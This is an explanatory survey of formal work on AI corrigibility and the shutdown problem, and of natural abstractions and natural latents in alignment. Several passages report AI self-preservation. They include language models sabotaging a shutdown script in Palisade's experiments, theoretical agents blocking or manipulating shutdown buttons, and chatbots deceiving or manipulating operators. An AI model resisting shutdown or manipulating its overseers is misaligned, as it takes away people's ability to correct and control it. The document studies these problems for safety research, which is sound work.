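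The commenter who invented Bob replied that they had thought about the passage for a few seconds, had what felt like a good idea, and found no faults in it after a few more minutes. The idea turned out to be very close to Armstrong's utility indifference, with a known change that prevents the agent from managing the news. The commenter thought this "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching between two goals without giving the AI an incentive to control the switch, and wondered why the book treated the problem as open.

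The commenter and MIRI define the problem differently. The commenter wants to remove any motive to interfere with the button. MIRI also wanted an agent that would keep the switching code if it could edit itself, and would install the same button in any AI it built. According to the history, MIRI now wishes it had called this a "preference-learning problem", because the real aim was an AI that keeps learning what people want without disabling or manipulating the process. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* likewise says that MIRI had the most trouble getting an agent to combine responding to the button, not manipulating it, and passing both traits on to its successors.

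The commenter seems right about the narrow problem. The history dismisses an unnamed "clever idea" because it would lead an AI to terrify its users after every setback so that they press the button. This criticism is fair to the 2015 formula, but not to a compensating utility term that takes the setback into account. MIRI is right about the wider problem, since Bob has no reason to keep his receiver working or to give one to a helper.

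Later results leave the wider problem unsettled. Holtman says that MIRI never proved corrigibility impossible, only that one approach failed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), however, shows that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in every environment of a broad class. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that it meets every requirement except the one about new agents, which an extension addresses. Others in the LessWrong discussion blamed the assumption that the agent maximizes expected utility. Soares and colleagues had earlier suggested that a solution might have to abandon that assumption, and some later models at least give up indifference between two utilities.

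One participant thought the mathematics had little to do with the AI agents people actually use. In an experiment by Palisade Research, language models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. When Neel Nanda and a colleague told the models that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the sabotage stopped. A Palisade researcher answered that models sometimes resisted even after many explicit instructions. Neither finding tests the theorems, which are about agents that maximize a known utility function.

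Raemon recalled that an earlier draft of the resources gave the technical intuitions from this work as the real reason for MIRI's confidence that the problem is hard. The workshops support that confidence only weakly. The account omits how many there were and how long they lasted, and there was no comparison group of less gifted mathematicians or of people with more experience building models. The account also comes from people who were already arguing that the problem is hard.

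The story is equally weak evidence that mathematical talent does not help with formalization. An Olympiad problem has a precise statement and a guaranteed solution. The people at the workshops had neither, and if the requirements conflict, no amount of talent would have satisfied them all. The commenter's quick success does not show a rare gift for choosing formalisms either, since the idea was already in the literature and the commenter may have absorbed parts of it over the years.

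The proofs are better evidence of where the difficulty lay, because they are short and easy to check. The cancellation takes three lines of algebra, and the impossibility result compares four rows of a table. It was harder to see that "maximize *N* otherwise" could conflict with the other requirements, and to find conditions precise enough to prove it.

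## Accepting shutdown: the same intuition in other formalisms

The utility-indifference model treats a button press as an event with a probability and does not model why anyone would press the button. Other researchers have formalized the same intuition using uncertainty about what people want, causal diagrams, incomplete preferences, and ranked utilities. The choice of formalism changed which theorems they could prove and how their models failed.

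### Uncertainty about what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human wants. The robot is considering an action that would give the human utility *U*. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

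Suppose the robot thinks *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human knows *U*, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action only when it would do harm. The robot therefore does not disable the off-switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative. The reason is the same as for the value of information. The robot learns from the human's decision whether *U* is positive, and free information cannot hurt someone who uses it well. If lightning hit the switch instead, the robot would learn nothing about *U*. Waiting for lightning is a mixture of acting and being off, so it can never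 beat the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the earlier indifference results.

Whether the robot should defer depends on the human's judgement. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than the 2 it expects from acting only when *e* is below 0.4. If the robot acts on its own best guess, it also has a 0.4 chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot waits only for a human who errs less often than it would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off-switch.

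They also consider a human who errs less often when more is at stake, and who lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)). A higher β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, the human errs 27% of the time when *U* is ±10, but only about 5 times in 100,000 when it is ±100. When *U* is ±10, waiting is worth 3.3, so the robot still waits.

The robot's own model may also be wrong. If it is 95% sure the action is good and the human errs 10% of the time, it expects a payoff of 9 from acting and 8.5 from waiting, so it acts. But if the true chance is 60%, acting is worth only 2 and waiting is worth 5. A robot that is completely certain of *U* waits only if the human never errs.

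Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers cannot solve the problem by making it unsure of everything. A robot that is too uncertain will wait, but it can't identify the best action to propose, and the lost value grows with the number of options.

In the basic game, the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source of information about *U* might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. In the first example, a test that is right 95% of the time would leave the robot more than 90% sure whether the action is good, so the robot would ignore a human who errs 10% of the time.

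*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the robot's uncertainty as a first move by Nature, which picks *U* and reveals it only to the human. Garber and colleagues (2025) studied a version in which the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. They found that giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait, because the human learns something from the robot's waiting.

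The off-switch game includes people's reasons for pressing the button, but it gives the robot a reason to defer only while the robot believes people judge better than it does. An off-switch is most needed when the robot wrongly believes its own judgment is better.

### Causal diagrams

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) started by asking what it would mean for a person to be in control, rather than from an agent's goal. They represented the situation as a causal diagram, with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. The diagram contains a chain of five nodes: the agent's first decision, the human's request, the agent's second decision, whether the system shuts down, and the human's utility. Separating the second decision from the shutdown lets the diagram represent an agent that tries to obey but has already built helpers that keep running.

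Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might persuade a user not to leave, or open a new chat window when the user closes the first. Carey and Everitt define three conditions for control:

- **Obedience:** the system is certain to shut down if the human requests it. The definition puts a request into the model by force, so it also covers situations in which the human would not have made one.
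- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect continuing to be worse than stopping. An agent can undermine this by deceiving them.
- **Caution:** the expected utility of shutting down is at least 0. Without this condition, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person could not afford to switch it off.

They call an agent that meets all three "shutdown instructable", and prove that its expected utility for the human is never negative:

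1. If continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent shuts down.
2. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping.
3. The agent therefore does at least as well as one that always stops, and by caution that is worth at least 0.

The diagram also shows why doing what people want differs from being under their control. Suppose the chatbot manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. Users get what they want. But if a user comes to care only about being obeyed, the same behaviour has a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. Turner had proposed testing whether, if people changed their minds, an agent would still leave them better off than shutting down would. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent passes this test for every change of mind that leaves the human vigilant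 if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

Carey and Everitt also used the diagram to compare earlier designs. One is causal indifference, Jessica Taylor's proposal to treat the press as an outside intervention. The agent scores each plan by adding how well it does with a press to how well it does without one. In the earlier construction example, building obedient machines scores 99 + 0 and building disobedient ones scores 100 − 1,000, so the agent now builds obedient machines. But it has no reason to keep the operator well informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's test cases, agents using either causal indifference or the original form of indifference manipulate the operator, whose expected utility falls to −1/4.

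An agent that learns what people want, like the robot in the off-switch game, fails a different test. A person wants one of three actions, and the agent can either leave the person alone or distort their answer about which one they want. Distorting the answer gives slightly higher utility if the agent can recover the original, so the agent distorts it and decodes it using the distortion model it thinks more likely. If the other model is true, the expected utility is −2/3. An agent that leaves the person alone and does as they ask gets 2/3 under either model.

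The main weakness of these definitions is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who had this function could tell the agent to maximize it. They reply that the definitions describe what other methods should aim for. For instance, penalties for side effects might produce caution, and tools for detecting lies might help people stay vigilant. But the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short.

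The definitions also allow some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would still let it run if the benefit of the cure outweighed the harm from the manipulation.

### Incomplete preferences

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) drops the assumption that the agent maximizes expected utility. It instead models the agent's preferences between lotteries over "trajectories" (complete sequences of states and actions). It splits the usual assumptions about rational choice into separate conditions, so that a designer can look for one that an agent could safely violate.

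In Thornley's First Theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause one. Two of the conditions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and that it doesn't mind the act of tampering with the button in itself.

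The Second Theorem shows how hard it is to have no preference about the button. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long life. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. Suppose its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer a long life with 3 facts to that short life. Each short life can therefore be matched by indifference with at most one long life, so the agent is indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In at least 30, it has a preference about when it shuts down.

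Under the Third Theorem's conditions, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the shutdown button. For example, if the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step, if that lets it discover the 101.

Thornley proposes solving this by giving up completeness. Someone who cannot choose between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea may still be unable to choose when the mountain hotel becomes £5 cheaper. This person has a "preferential gap" between the two holidays, because if they were indifferent, the £5 would have decided it. Thornley wants agents to have such a gap between any two lives of different lengths, but to prefer more facts to fewer when the lengths are the same. The fact-finding agent would then have no preference in any of the 36 pairs.

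A second rule covers actions that only change the chance of an early shutdown. Suppose an agent discovers 10 facts a day and has a 90% chance of shutting down after one day and a 10% chance of shutting down after two. By giving up 2 facts on the first day, it can block the button and reverse those chances. Blocking raises the expected number of facts from 11 to 17, so an ordinary maximizer blocks the button. The rule makes the agent compare the actions separately for each shutdown time. Leaving the button alone gives 10 facts instead of 8 if the agent runs for one day, and 20 instead of 18 if it runs for two, so the agent doesn't block the button.

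Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave neutrally between lengths of life, in experiments that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes. The agents moved around small grids with walls, coins to collect and a button that made the game last longer. The training reward was smaller when an agent kept choosing games of the same length. Cullen and colleagues measured two things:

- **Neutrality** is the entropy of the game's length. With two possible lengths, it is 1 bit if the agent chooses each half the time, and 0.47 bits if it chooses one of them 90% of the time.
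- **Usefulness** is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could collect in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this safety greatly reduces what the agent achieves. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 2 in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 2, while a neutral agent averages 1.5. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5, and its Usefulness would still be perfect. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off with the money. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores that the button affects how long the game lasts.

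Cullen and colleagues recognize that Usefulness differs from ordinary usefulness. Some of the loss is also hard to avoid, because an agent that stays on longer whenever this earns more coins has a reason to resist shutdown. Neutrality alone doesn't stop the agent from delaying shutdown either, since it does so half the time in the grids. Thornley's approach also needs the second rule and some drawback to interfering to get an agent that leaves the button alone.

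Thorstad also objects to the First Theorem. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that respects people's wishes may also dislike disobeying. Such an agent violates the theorem's condition that the agent doesn't mind tampering.

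Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering, but doubted that anyone could be confident of the result. An agent trained not to block the button might still make threats, build a decoy button or copy itself. It might also dislike tampering too weakly to pass up an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad replies that these problems matter only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after people have told it to stop. Palisade's experiments with language models, which Thorstad reviews, give some support to each side. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that telling the models to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4.

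### Ranked utilities

Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, returned to the off-switch game and gave the agent five utilities in order of importance:

1. waiting for the human's approval, which scores +1, while acting without it or switching itself off scores −1
2. keeping the off-switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. having little impact on what could happen later
5. doing the task

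The agent maximizes a weighted sum, with weights chosen so that the lower utilities can never outweigh the first. Suppose the task utility lies between −10 and 10 and the weights are 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the first utility's weighted value by 2 × 43 = 86. The agent can gain at most 2 × 22 + 21 + 2 × 10 = 85 from truthfulness, low impact and the task, so it waits.

Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits, tells the truth and preserves the switch. Nayebi also extends this guarantee to games with many rounds and to new agents that inherit the same utilities. If the agent learns its utilities imperfectly, the probability of failure has an upper limit proportional to the error. With the weights above, an error of up to 0.1 in the total utility gives a limit of 93%, which is too high to offer much assurance. Wider gaps between the weights lower the limit,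 but larger weights also magnify errors in the utilities they multiply.

The weighted sum is still a single number. The agent defers because its most important utility directly rewards waiting, whereas the robot in the off-switch game waits because it expects to learn something. Nayebi's guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the human's judgement, but this also means the self-driving car would wait for the toddler's approval. Nayebi proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent, so to show that this agent benefits people, he has to assume vigilance and caution, two conditions from Carey and Everitt.

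Another of Nayebi's results is that no program can check every possible agent for safety. The proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, which no program can solve in general:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether an agent will ever do something forbidden.
2. Take any program and build an agent that runs it, does one forbidden thing if the program stops, and otherwise does nothing.
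3. By checking this agent, the checker would determine whether the program stops. Since that is impossible in general, the checker cannot exist.

This result does not rule out proving that a particular agent is safe, and Nayebi's own theorem is such a proof. The result matters for hacked agents, because they may no longer have the five utilities. Nayebi also shows that checking is feasible over a fixed number of steps, though a guarantee for 1,000 steps does not cover step 1,001.

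The first version of the paper, from July 2025, counted the off-switch as working if pressing it led to an "off" state, but it defined "off" states to include whatever state resulted from pressing the switch. By this definition, every switch worked, even one with a cut wire, so the second utility could never penalize anything. The February 2026 version defines an "off" state as one in which the agent really is off. It also compares each action's effects with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so it no longer attributes to the agent changes that occur on their own. The theorem about always waiting has the same wording in both versions, but "preserving the switch" is meaningful only in the second.

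Designers would still need to measure all five utilities in a real system. One open problem Nayebi lists is extending the measures of honesty and impact from short chats to agents that work for hours.

### One disagreement in four models

Suppose an agent is 95% sure that its plan is good, and the people in charge make the wrong decision one time in ten. The four models treat this case very differently.

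| Formalism | What happens | What it made visible | What it hid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about what people want | The agent acts without asking | A human decision is evidence about what people want | The agent may influence that decision |
| Causal diagrams | The agent counts as disobedient if it would ignore a request | Control can fail at several separate points | Someone has to know the true utility function |
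| Incomplete preferences | The agent leaves the button alone if interfering has a cost | Completeness forces a useful agent to care about the button | A longer life may be worth having, and people have reasons for pressing |
| Ranked utilities | The agent waits for approval | Obedience has to outweigh everything else the agent could gain | The human may judge badly |

If the agent's confidence is justified, it does best on average by acting without asking, and waiting wastes some of its ability. But waiting is much safer when the confidence is misplaced. No theorem establishes which risk is worse, so the choice of formalism depends partly on how much the designers trust the agent's judgement.

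The formalisms can also be combined. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to every action in a game where an AI assists a person. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of a lower-ranked good can make up for losing a higher-ranked one.

All four models assume that the agent knows who is asking it to stop. But an agent built on a language model may receive a shutdown request as a message that anyone could have written. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which lists Thornley as a contact author, inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and lets the agent verify the sender's signature before deciding whether to stop. Without that check, it would be unclear whether an agent that kept working was resisting shutdown or sensibly ignoring an impostor.

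## Natural abstractions: from a hypothesis about concepts to natural latents

The shutdown models assume that an agent and its operators agree on what counts as "off", "approval" or "harm". A trained neural network forms its own concepts, and we can't be sure they match ours. The same problem affects any utility function meant to describe what people want. People care about apples and music rather than the positions of particles, so someone has to define these higher-level things before a utility function can refer to them.

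Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that different minds studying the same world settle on many of the same concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, describes these concepts as fairly short summaries that keep the information relevant for prediction. Minds might describe a spinning gear by its speed, mass or temperature, but hardly any would track the jiggling of one particular atom.

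If the hypothesis is true, an advanced AI will have something close to our concepts of a tree and a person. Researchers could look for those concepts inside the network, and designers could refer to them when specifying the AI's goal. If the hypothesis is false, researchers will have to find a way to make the AI use human concepts. Its truth would not be enough to solve alignment, since an AI could share our concept of harm without wanting to avoid harm.

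Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to everyday evidence that different learners form similar concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what it could refer to. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. But such agreement isn't guaranteed because, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued, two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures.

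The informal hypothesis is also hard to refute, because a defender can always dismiss a mismatch as an exception. Readers have therefore asked which systems count as minds and how many of them must agree.

### Information at a distance

Wentworth's first formalism treated an abstraction of a thing as the information about it that still matters far away. The main result was *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line.

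Suppose the message is "yes" or "no" with equal chance, and each player gets it wrong 10% of the time. The mutual information between the original message and the current one is 0.53 bits after one step, 0.08 after five and 0.008 after ten. If every player at least speaks at the same volume as the one before, the last player can still tell how loudly the first one spoke. The theorem generalizes this contrast:

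1. Let *M*₀ be the original message and *Mₙ* the message after *n* steps. Passing a message on cannot add information about *M*₀, so the mutual information between *M*₀ and *Mₙ* never rises.
2. Mutual information cannot fall below zero, so it approaches a limit.
3. Near that limit, each further step loses almost nothing.
4. A step loses nothing at all only if some feature of *Mₙ* always equals some feature of *Mₙ*₊₁, and that feature carries all the information about *M*₀. Wentworth calls this a "deterministic constraint".

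Physical influences also travel through many layers, as when a toaster's heat passes through the air to a distant thermometer. In a closed box of gas, information passes from each moment to the next, and chaotic collisions scramble almost all of it. The energy, the number of molecules and the volume survive, and these are among the quantities physicists use to describe a gas.

Information can also survive when a constraint holds only in the limit. Suppose we cut two new strings to match an old one, throw the old one away, and keep repeating this with each new string. Every cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ. Because the number of strings doubles each generation, the errors add σ²/2, σ²/4, σ²/8 and so on to the variance of the average length, for a total of σ². Even after infinitely many generations, the average gives as much information about the first string's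 length as a single measurement with error σ.

Leon Lang, another alignment researcher, commented that the mathematics seemed "pretty tautological", though he found it interesting. The feature that survives can simply be P(*M*₀ | *Mₙ*), the probability distribution of the original message given the current one. By the theorem, this distribution is then all we need to predict *M*₀, and it eventually stops changing.

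The theorem allows the surviving summary to be long. If every player repeats a long message perfectly, the "summary" is the entire message. Wentworth had nevertheless cited the theorem as a reason to expect short summaries. Lang raised this problem in a March 2023 critique written with Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner. They also objected to the infinite limit. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theory of what survives at infinite distance would not count it as an abstraction.

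### Only finitely many windows

In February 2022, Wentworth tried a definition that did not need a chain of layers. It defined an abstraction as information that a system stores redundantly, so that we can recover it from many different parts. For example, we can tell how fast a whole gear is turning from any small patch of it. To isolate this information, we imagine picking one part of the system at random, replacing its state with a new one drawn from its probability distribution given all the other parts, and repeating this forever. The redundant information is whatever this process never erases.

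This definition fails for finite systems. Suppose we draw a coin from the bag that holds one coin with a 90% chance of heads and one with 10%, and toss it 1,000 times. Each replacement toss will probably resemble the other 999, so the record shows which coin we drew for an extremely long time. But eventually an unlikely run of replacements turns mostly heads into mostly tails. The process ultimately erases all information about the original coin, so no information counts as redundant under the definition. The coin's identity survives only if there are infinitely many tosses.

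Nate Soares, who co-wrote the corrigibility paper, ran into the same difficulty when he tried to understand the theory. In a long discussion with Wentworth, he kept constructing examples to test the main theorem and learned that it required infinitely many variables. He then asked how it could explain the concept of a window, since the world has only finitely many windows. Soares did not doubt that the theorem was true, but in his own review, also from March 2023, he called Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming".

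Soares shared the hope behind the work. Short of simulating every molecule in a gas, the best way to predict one molecule's velocity after a long time is to use a standard formula based on the gas's energy. Even a superintelligence would need the concept of energy, or something equivalent. Soares wanted to know how far this extends to messier concepts such as windows, but the theorem could not help with that.

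Soares found a similar gap in another of Wentworth's results, a generalization of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. The result is roughly that if a few numbers can summarize everything a large data set reveals about some unknown quantity, the data must follow a distribution of a particular convenient form. Soares objected that the theorem assumes the short summary exists, which was what needed explaining. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap.

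In December 2022, Wentworth proposed a third definition, the smallest latent variable that makes the parts of a system independent. By the end of 2023, he and David Lorell had combined it with the idea of redundancy in what they called natural latents. They said the framework handled approximation well, and that this had been a major missing piece.

### Mediation and redundancy

Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of a system, and let Λ be a latent variable. In the 2025 version, Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

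- **Mediation:** the parts are independent given Λ, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Mediation requires Λ to contain everything the parts have in common, and redundancy excludes anything else. Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of a gas as an example. We can determine the temperature almost exactly from any fair-sized chunk of the gas, and once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk give us practically no information about those of a distant one.

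Both conditions can hold approximately, with the errors measured in bits. The mediation error is the mutual information that remains between the parts once we know Λ. The redundancy error for a part is H(Λ | *Xⱼ*), the uncertainty about Λ that remains once we know that part.

Suppose we draw a coin from the bag and toss it 20 times. Let *X*₁ be the first ten tosses and *X*₂ the last ten. Given the coin's identity, the two halves are independent, so the mediation error is 0. Before any tosses, our uncertainty about the coin's identity is 1 bit. Ten tosses reduce it to 0.0027 bits on average, because seven or more heads almost certainly mean the 90% coin. The coin's identity is therefore a natural latent with a very small error.

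It is only an approximate one, because the 10% coin can land heads ten times in a row. Even a million tosses could all land heads, so a theory without approximation would not apply to this coin.

With only one toss in each half, no exact natural latent exists either, and the obvious approximate ones are poor:

1. Redundancy requires *f*₁(*X*₁) to equal *f*₂(*X*₂) for every pair of results that can occur.
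2. Heads–heads and heads–tails can both occur, so *f*₂ has the same value for heads as for tails. Tails–heads and heads–heads show the same for *f*₁.
3. Λ is therefore a constant. But a constant explains nothing, and the two tosses are not independent.

The constant has a mediation error of 0.32 bits, which is all the information the two tosses share. The coin's identity has no mediation error, but one toss leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

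Wentworth and Lorell's example is harder. Carol has a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she tosses it in two batches of 1,000. Given the exact bias, the batches are independent, but a batch reveals the bias only to within about 0.03. They therefore consider the median, which shows whether a batch had more heads or more tails. The second batch predicts the first batch's median with an error of only 0.058 bits, since the medians are likely to differ only if the bias is close to ½.

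The median meets the redundancy condition well, but it is a poor mediator because it leaves out much of what the two batches share. If the first batch has 700 heads, we expect about 700 in the second, not just more than 500. The batches share about 3.9 bits. Recording which of ten equal bands the proportion of heads falls into would keep more of this information, but when the proportion is near the edge of a band, the two batches often fall into different bands.

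| Latent variable | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| More heads or more tails in the first batch | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| Which of ten bands the first batch falls into | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Exact bias | 0 | unlimited |

More tosses would not remove the trade-off, because they would make each batch's estimate more precise but also make the batches share finer details that the latent has to capture. The two conditions fit a latent with a few distinct values much better than one that varies smoothly.

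### When one agent's latent is a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but may explain them with different latents, each satisfying mediation. They prove that Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if Alice's latent is natural.

The "if" part has a short proof when both conditions hold exactly:

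1. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals both *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂).
2. Fix any value of Bob's latent. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are now independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too.
3. These two quantities are always equal. If they could still vary, learning one would reveal the other, and they would not be independent. They must therefore be constant.
4. Each value of Bob's latent thus allows only one value of Alice's, which makes her latent a function of his.

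For the "only if" part, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent. Once we know *X*₁, we can learn nothing more about it from *X*₂, so mediation holds trivially. He could equally use *X*₂. A latent that is a function of each latent Bob might use must therefore be a function of *X*₁ alone and of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

One reader pointed out that the theorem holds only if Alice's latent satisfies mediation. Otherwise she could choose a constant, which is a function of any variable but contains no information about the world.

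In the approximate version, the uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is at most the sum of Bob's mediation error and Alice's redundancy errors for the two parts. With 20 tosses of the coin from the bag, this uncertainty is at most 0.0054 bits. For Carol's coin, Wentworth and Lorell show that the exact bias determines the median to within 0.12 bits, and they leave it to the reader to reduce this bound to 0.058. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits. The argument works for any finite number of tosses, which answers Soares's complaint about windows. The bound becomes much weaker with many separate parts, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the parts into a few large chunks.

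The guarantee is only that Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob's may also contain a great deal that Alice's lacks, such as where the coin was minted. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

This is a strong result by Wentworth's own test for ad hoc definitions. The two conditions are not arbitrary, because any guarantee of translation under these assumptions requires both.

Wentworth and Lorell argue only informally that real minds will use natural latents; the theorem does not prove it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what the parts have in common, so it should suit a system with little room to store or send information. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so it should suit a system that cannot rely on any single input.

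An earlier version of the paper used a looser redundancy condition. Either part alone had to reveal as much about Λ as both parts together, but some uncertainty about Λ could remain. This covered more cases but gave a weaker guarantee. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that a latent of the stricter kind exists wherever one of the looser kind does, which would let them switch conditions without losing any cases. They later found a fatal flaw in the proof. The question is still open, but the main theorem does not depend on the answer.

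### What the theorem leaves to the modeller

Chan, Lang and Jenner had also complained that many of Wentworth's claims had only rough proof sketches. They wrote out full proofs of two of these claims, including the telephone theorem. Wentworth replied that researchers should add formality only when it is the right formality, and that finite approximations were clearly the right setting, though he didn't yet know how to handle them. Jenner agreed that formalizing the wrong setting helps little, but thought more precision would have led to true results sooner.

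Later work partly supports each of them. More careful proofs about infinite systems would not have produced a theory of finite ones. But Soares needed only a few small examples to discover that the theory did not cover finite systems, and anyone could have tried such examples earlier. The theorem that eventually replaced the infinite ones is easy to prove, but it took four years to find the two conditions it depends on.

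The 2025 theorem answers the objections about infinite limits and missing proofs. Others remain, because they concern what the formalism represents.

One criticism is that information theory does not account for computation, as in the case of the hash function. Alice's latent could be a scrambled version of Bob's, so that each determines the other but neither agent could feasibly translate between them. When people hope that an AI will share our concepts, they mean that we will be able to recognize them. Wentworth agreed with this criticism in 2023, but the new conditions still use only entropy and probability.

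The result also depends on how we divide the world into parts. Suppose a coin toss puts two particles at the far left or the far right of a long tube, and each then gets its own small, normally distributed displacement. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the particles' positions, "left or right" is a natural latent, because either position reveals it and it explains everything the two have in common. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. These two numbers are independent, so "left or right" is no longer a natural latent, and the only one is a constant. Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, which gives us a strongly preferred way to divide the world into regions of space and time. Jenner was sceptical, since the midpoint is a reasonable description too. The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on the division.

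The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions, but an advanced AI would presumably predict many things better than we do. A reader suggested that if the theorem held for nearly equal predictions, people could count on being able to translate an AI's concepts in any area where it predicted only slightly better than they did. Wentworth agreed that this would follow, but said that the theorem does not always hold when predictions differ slightly. He said that a version of natural latents based on the lengths of computer programs does allow for small differences.

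Finally, nobody has shown which everyday concepts are natural latents. One reader asked about the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor are three objects, but you can't tell from any one of them that there are three. Soares expected that once the definition is loose enough to include windows, the world will contain a vast number of natural abstractions. Which ones a mind uses would then depend on its design, training and goals. The theorem would still hold, but there would be less reason to hope that an AI's concepts will match ours.

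### Condensation

A natural latent has to be recoverable from every part of the system, a condition that often fails. Suppose three large boxes of doughnuts either all contain mostly big doughnuts or all contain mostly small ones. The first two boxes are also either both mostly vanilla or both mostly chocolate, while the third has its own mixture of flavours. Any latent that makes the boxes independent must include the flavour shared by the first two, but that flavour cannot be recovered from the third box. The three boxes therefore have no natural latent, even though "size" and "flavour" are sensible concepts for describing them.

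Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows many latents, each relevant to some of the parts. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) with the example of an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions. The clerk answers from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible.

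Suppose each question asks for the full contents of one box. The shared size and shared flavour each take 1 bit to record, and the remaining details of each box take 10 bits.

| Question | One big notebook | One notebook per box | Shared notebooks for size and flavour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 32 | 12 | 12 |
| Box 3 | 32 | 11 | 11 |
| Boxes 1 and 2 | 32 | 24 | 22 |
| All three boxes | 32 | 35 | 32 |

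A single big notebook saves space overall, but the clerk has to carry more than a small question needs. Separate notebooks repeat what the boxes have in common. With shared notebooks, the clerk never carries more than the joint entropy of the answers, the least possible, and Eisenstat calls such an arrangement perfect. *Condensation and relevance* (2026) uses this to distinguish condensation from ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together.

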